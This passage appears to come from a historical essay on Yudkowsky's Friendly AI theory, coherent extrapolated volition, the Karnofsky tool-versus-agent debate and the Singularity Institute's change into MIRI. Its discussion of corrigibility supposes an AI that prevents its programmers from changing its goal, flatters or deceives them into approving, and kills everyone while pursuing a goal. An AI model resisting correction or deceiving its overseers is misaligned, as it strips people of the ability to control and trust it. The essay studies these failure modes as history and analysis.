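Yudkowsky's solution, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its stated goals as estimates of something outside itself. What the programmers say then counts as evidence about the goal. For example, an AI that runs a city's traffic and is told to minimise accidents might work out that the safest policy is to keep every car parked. If the programmers object, the AI would treat their objection as evidence that it has misjudged the goal.

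Suppose first that the AI's goal is correct by definition. The AI learns something about the programmers from the objection, but it has no reason to change. New instructions would put cars back on the road and cause accidents, so by its own standard it should prevent the programmers from changing its instructions.

Now suppose that the AI is trying to do what the programmers were attempting to describe. It gives a probability of 90% to "minimise accidents" and 10% to "minimise accidents while people still get where they are going". If the first description were right, there would be only a 2% chance of the programmers objecting to parked cars. If the second were right, the chance would be 90%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the second description after the objection is

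(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.09 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 83%

The AI should now let the cars move. It also had a reason to consult the programmers beforehand, because silencing them would have left it with a 10% chance of pursuing the wrong goal. The AI with the fixed goal starts with the first description at 100% and the alternative at zero, so no evidence can raise the alternative's probability.

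The calculation works only if the AI already treats the programmers' words as evidence in the right way. An AI that counted any approving remark in its favour could flatter or deceive people into approving. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI also model the causes that had produced its goals, so that it could recognise a programmer's error. But the programmers would still have to build in a correct standard for what counts as an error.

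Sceptics imagined an AI that, when told to solve the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, turned the solar system into computers and killed everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that this example is frightening only because everyone who hears it recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. He was optimistic that if an AI could fully understand the judgment people use to recognise this, its designers might not have to compromise. But an AI also has to be built to act on this understanding.

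### The optimization process, 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated his full change of mind to "late 2002". In April 2002 he had released a draft of a paper on how natural selection produced human intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's design for an AI looked much like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for human engineers to understand while they were building it.

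Yudkowsky recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that an unfinished science-fiction story changed his view. The story involved a physical effect that reached back through time and guaranteed a particular outcome. Because the outcome had to happen, everything that led to it, back to the start, had to happen too. The effect steered events as reliably as any planner, even though it had no thoughts or wishes.

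Yudkowsky had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. A third example that resembled neither led him to see all three as "optimization processes", which push the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes.

This meant thinking of an AI as a mechanism instead of a person. The mechanism takes in information, predicts what each possible action would lead to, scores the results with a utility function and takes the action that scores best. With a different utility function, the same mechanism would steer towards a different future. The ability to predict and plan does not itself favour a good outcome, so greater intelligence would only make the AI better at reaching whatever its utility function scored highly.

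In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, though he was unsure whether a superintelligence could devote itself to filling the universe with paperclips. He now concluded that it could, and that his 1997 design would definitely have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is a plausible result for a machine that gathers tools while it searches for an ultimate goal that reasoning alone can never supply.

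He also changed his plans. He had argued that the risk of going ahead without full knowledge was worth taking, but he now saw that going ahead would have killed him. Being more careful than rival projects would not have protected him, because even the best available design could be fatal. Although he knew it would lower his status among AI researchers, he decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code, and he still had not started in 2008.

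The surviving documents are consistent with this date but do not establish it exactly. On 9 December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence if somebody provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. He explained that the institute worked on AI because too few people cared about enhancement and computers kept getting faster. A reader who quoted this in 2008 could not tell whether he had written it before or after his change of mind. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The institute cancelled Flare the same year. By May 2004 he was using the new idea in print, and he listed directed evolution of an AI among the easy ways to exterminate humanity.

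### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an update to one part of his theory, the definition of Friendliness. Under the 2001 definition, an AI would study human minds and separate what people share from what belongs to individual personalities. It would work from the more widely shared parts towards a "normative altruism". In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced this with a prediction of what humanity itself would want under better conditions.

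Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not his "volition", because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agree.

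Yudkowsky described three ways in which the prediction could become unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred's later wishes may depend on chance, or on choices he has not yet made.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

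The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, not just how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. It would need much more agreement to push humanity towards a specific future than to prevent one. If a young AI found people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it was supposed to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

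This definition fits the 2001 architecture, because people's extrapolated wishes are facts outside the AI that it can only estimate. But Yudkowsky did not know how to carry out the extrapolation, and described the central step as "something complicated". It is also uncertain how much people's wishes would agree, even with better information, and an AI that shut down whenever they disagreed might be safe but do very little.

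He thought it was harder to give an AI any lasting goal that did not kill everyone by accident than to settle the definition. An AI that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He wrote that until somebody solved that problem, the intentions of an AI's designer would make no difference to the result.

### Hibbard and Legg

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a different reason for thinking it was a mistake to focus on the designers' intentions. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by companies and governments, which would choose profit or power as the AIs' values. He added that the institute's guidelines made this easy because they left programmers to interpret terms such as "good" and "mistaken". The 2001 definition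 of Friendliness did not help either, since only an AI that was already superintelligent could apply it. He wanted a public movement strong enough to win regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

The institute had given two reasons for opposing regulation, both of which Hibbard quoted. Yudkowsky expected that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard answered that trusting individuals' good intentions had proved dangerous in the past. He drafted a regulation at the institute's request, and he accused the institute's members of contempt for democracy.

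Hibbard's forecast of who would own the most powerful systems has held up well, unlike the institute's second reason. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought many of his old hopes for science and private industry were as misguided as hopes for government, although he still doubted that governments would act sensibly. But Hibbard assumed that whoever built an AI could give it the values they chose. If nobody knows how to do that, no builder can comply with a law requiring good values. Regulators could still ban building such an AI, but Yudkowsky had rejected that policy too.

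In October 2008 Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the new caution in a reply to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He described Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AI afterwards. He thought anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would build one first.

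Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate part to add to an AI: "Do the right thing" "is not a module, it is the AI." To him, working on Friendly AI meant working on AI while ruling out the many unstable designs. He said he had already found some basic problems that looked fatal to him, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He argued that the standard they had to meet was fixed by nature and would not drop because time was short. Researchers had to forget their rivals to see what the problem required.

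Legg answered that this strengthened his point, because a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods was unlikely to finish first or affect the outcome. He would rather have a machine that would "only probably" kill everyone than one whose builders had never considered safety. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

Suppose a careful group has a 2% chance of finishing first, and its AI would certainly be safe. Its work adds two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. If the likely winner's AI has a 1% chance of being safe, and the same people could instead raise that to 6%, they would add about five points. Legg's advice is better if partial precautions can achieve that much. Yudkowsky thought they would achieve almost nothing, because an AI that was nearly right would still kill everyone.

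## How the Singularity Institute became MIRI, 2005–2013

After Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write an AI, the Singularity Institute needed donors and researchers more than programmers. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it soon won the support of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in a fundraiser from December 2005 to February 2006, and joined the institute's advisers in the fundraiser's last week. According to Timelines, he and his foundation remained important donors until 2015.

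The institute was still small five years later. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011. In the notes, Karnofsky (2011) put its spending at about $500,000 a year and its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000. Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half.

Thiel also backed the Singularity Summit, a public conference that the institute held every year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. It made a small profit and drew a much wider audience than the mailing lists had. Many of the speakers shared the Extropians' interests. *DeepMind and Google* (2019), by the journalist Hal Hodson, lists "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies" among the 2010 talks. Thiel told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would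 take too long to arrive, which had been Yudkowsky's worry in 1996.

### OpenCog and LessWrong

In 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Goertzel wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can handle the whole range of human intellectual tasks. The next year a grant from the institute helped start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that used software from Goertzel's company, Novamente. Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer.

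The institute was funding OpenCog, an open AGI project, the same year Yudkowsky explained why he would not write one himself. It lost interest in OpenCog after Emerson left, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. By the 2011 interview, the policy had changed completely. Karnofsky suggested that the institute prove its ability by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition software, and its staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous.

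Yudkowsky had hoped since 2003 to attract brilliant programmers by writing about rationality. He wrote several hundred essays on the subject, known as the Sequences, mostly on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, and used them in February 2009 to start a community site, LessWrong. The institute soon described the site as a key venue for recruitment, and many of its Visiting Fellows had first heard of the institute there. His fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, begun in 2010, brought in several of the larger donors.

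### What the institute told the tax authorities

The institute originally stated on its annual tax form that its main purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. It changed the wording three times, and Timelines quotes each version.

| Tax years | Main purpose | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | Develop a safe, stable, self-modifying AGI, and foster a community of researchers | The research community, which was to work on AGI as well as on Friendly AI | Building a Friendly AI as the only aim |
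| 2010–2012 | Develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and foster research on safe AGI | Theory, and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology in general | The promise to develop an AGI itself, and support for AGI research of every kind |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | Raising awareness, advising other people, and building such an intelligence only "as necessary" | The research community, and dangers from other technologies |

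The 2007 wording promised to encourage AGI research in general, which is odd for an institute whose leading thinker believed that a carelessly built AGI would kill everyone. It makes more sense as a description of Goertzel's programme, and the institute dropped the promise in the year he left. In the 2013 version, the institute assumes that somebody will create a superhuman intelligence and takes responsibility for the result, whoever that is. It still did not rule out building one itself, but this, the founders' whole purpose, now came last in a list of four activities.

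### Karnofsky's critique

Donors kept asking GiveWell about the institute. GiveWell (2010) told its readers that Karnofsky did not think the institute was a strong opportunity to do good, but that he planned to attend that year's Summit and was open to changing his mind. On 11 May 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong. He advised against giving the institute money, although he considered preventing human extinction a promising cause for charity and had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them.

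Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superhuman AGI with a "Friendly" utility function, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that the function was safe. He put the chance that switching it on would lead to disaster at more than 90%. The proof might contain a mistake or rest on a poor definition of safety, as often happens in cryptography even after decades of work on such proofs. The AGI might also have the right goal but a faulty picture of the world. He had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this plan allowed for no tests.

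Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer alternative, which he called a "tool". A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then reports the answer with its reasons. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but does not drive the car. An "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that an AGI could too. People could then ask it for help with the problem of Friendliness, and test any proposed utility function before giving it to an agent. He argued that by assuming an AGI had to be an agent, the institute was promoting the more dangerous design.

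Karnofsky also doubted that the theory would ever be useful. He thought it would matter only if AGI arrived suddenly in a world much like that of 2012. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, people would have far better tools for studying the problem by the time it became urgent. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed, and thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that the institute would probably have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to increase that risk.

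His criticisms of the organisation were just as severe:

- It had published an enormous amount without answering these objections clearly.
- It had few impressive endorsements. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported it, but from their talks at the Summits Karnofsky thought that they disagreed with its views on AI.
- Its staff believed that they were unusually rational, yet they had not tested this by attempting anything that outsiders could recognise as an achievement.
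- They seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of on AI or the theory of Friendliness.
- In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, out of a budget of $541,080.

Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, and so did the institute's staff, who had told him in 2011 that other people made the argument on their behalf.

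### The replies

Yudkowsky answered only the point about tools. He argued that a tool that could plan better than people would work nothing like Google Maps internally. It could not check every possible plan, so it would need clever ways of searching. His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to find a method that solves any position in at most twenty moves, and they had to do original research and write new programs to find it. To beat them, a tool would have to do the same, and its designers would need to understand what such a process might do.

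Reporting the answer is also difficult. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check its reasons, so somebody has to decide what the user should see. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program succeeds if the user ends up with accurate beliefs. It predicts that he will certainly die soon. The prediction leads him to kill himself, which makes it accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

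The example shows that "just report the answer" is an incomplete instruction when the answer is too complicated to show in full, and that what the instruction leaves out resembles the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2000. It doesn't show that every tool is dangerous, because this program chooses its words for their effect on the patient, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do.

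Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent in not treating tools as the obvious solution. He replied that I. J. Good, Vinge and the leading AI researchers had not done so either, and that much software acts without asking anyone, including factory robots and programs that trade shares. He questioned Karnofsky's 90% chance of disaster, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He said that human values were complicated, but not infinitely so, and that he had never thought a proof would guarantee safety, because most of the difficulty lay in deciding what to prove.

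Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director since November 2011, argued more simply that people will want to build agents because agents are useful. Even if the first six teams to reach AGI were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent. If each of seven teams has a 10% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The risk is greater if Karnofsky's own description is right, because programmers who can easily replace "carry out the action" with "report it" can as easily change it back. AI companies have since deliberately made that change by connecting language models that only produced text to software that acts on it.

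Karnofsky had foreseen part of this reply. He thought anyone reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security rather than theory. That is a good objection to the institute's plan, but it gives no reason to expect tools to remain tools.

Muehlhauser denied that the institute's case depended on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research could improve the odds, whether the change took days or decades. The institute wanted to train specialists who could judge which designs, including tools, were dangerous. Karnofsky responded that such a broad mission made donations harder to justify. Donors can check whether an institute has delivered a particular piece of mathematics it promised, but if it promises general expertise,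 they have to trust its people.

Muehlhauser conceded most of Karnofsky's criticism of the organisation. He explained that the staff had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem, and they had neither. In the comments under Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled telephoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most were pleased and said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He was tempted to say that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the institute himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

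### A new name and a narrower programme

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation in California that taught courses on new technology. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told donors that most of the money would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". As part of the sale the institute agreed to change its name, so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

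MIRI (2013) explained that it had deliberately chosen a general name after market research. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The new name also suited a move towards technical research. Singularity University had taken over the Summit, and a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, now ran the rationality training.

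MIRI's announcement did not mention the drift in the meaning of "singularity", though people often use it to explain the change of name. That explanation came from supporters. One of them, commenting on LessWrong under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, welcomed the new name because the old word had "pretty much lost its meaning". The complaint was not new, since Yudkowsky had been separating the word's three meanings since 2007, and it may well have made the name easier to give up. The word later recovered, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) used it for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion.

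MIRI insisted that its mission had always been to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. This claim is hard to reconcile with the tax forms, but MIRI's daily work did change. *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), published when MIRI opened its new website, described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. In April, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

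The mathematics had started with a workshop in November 2012. MIRI (2013) named four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. They were interested in how an AI could keep rewriting itself without losing its goal. Such an AI has to judge whether its next version will reason correctly, and results in logic make this difficult. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false".

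Christiano proposed using probabilities in place of truth. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between two numbers *a* and *b*, it should be certain that the probability lies between them. The group showed that a system can meet this condition without contradiction, as long as it never knows its own probabilities exactly. The result applied to an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power, so it was far from a design for an AI. But it was a theorem that outsiders could check, which was the kind of achievement Karnofsky had said was missing. MIRI held three more workshops by September 2013. Christiano was still developing the idea when Karnofsky talked to MIRI's staff that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

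### DeepMind and other claims of influence

The institute's largest effect on AI may have been unintended. The founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, met Thiel through the Summit, and the company got its first large investment from him.

Hodson interviewed 25 people for his account, most of them anonymously, but Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, declined to take part. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit and spoke there in August 2010, naming DeepMind in public for the first time. His main aim was to get a minute with Thiel, who then provided £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a biography, gave a similar account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He said Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit, caught his interest with a remark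 about the bishop and the knight in chess, and went to his house the next day to ask for money. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that the chess conversation happened at a party at Thiel's home and that Thiel invested about $2.25 million.

These accounts differ on where the conversation took place, but they agree on the chess, the follow-up meeting and, allowing for the exchange rate, the amount. Yudkowsky's part is less certain. According to a blogger's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Shane Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Some people have also credited Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute. Tallinn corrected this under the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying he had joined only the later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

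Mallaby doubts that other investors would have come forward without the Summit, since in his view nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Legg had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. By 2010, Legg had co-founded a company that was trying to do so, with money from the institute's main donor.

The institute also influenced people who were worried about AI. The 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Karnofsky had written in 2012 that his views were open to revision, and these grants are fairly strong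 evidence that he revised them.

### A break or a continuation?

Yudkowsky describes his change of mind in about 2002 as the important event in this history. The institute's tax forms broadly support his account, although the institute took some years to adopt his new view and funded OpenCog in the meantime.

Critics of the movement see much less change. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), group transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism with two related movements, and trace them all to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who hope for AGI and people who fear it both imagine a future in which superior minds replace or transform humanity, and that both groups helped start the race to build AGI. The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues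 that the singularity is bad science that promises an escape from death and suits the interests of very rich men.

The critics are right about the people and the money. The Summits presented the old Extropian hopes alongside the new warnings, Thiel paid for both, and DeepMind, for example, benefited from both fear and enthusiasm. Even *Practically a Book Review*, by a writer sympathetic to the field, says AI safety began as the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists". Yudkowsky never gave up the hope either. Coherent extrapolated volition was still a plan for a superintelligence, and he still thought a good outcome would be enormously valuable.

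But an idea's origins are poor evidence about whether it is true. Whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on what its makers can control, and someone could reject every Extropian principle and still reach Yudkowsky's conclusion. His recommendations also changed a great deal, whatever he continued to hope for.

By 2025 MIRI had turned from mathematics back to public argument. That September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AIs by training them and do not understand what results, so nobody can give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call on governments to agree to a worldwide ban on the work and enforce it, the kind of law Yudkowsky had opposed in 2000.
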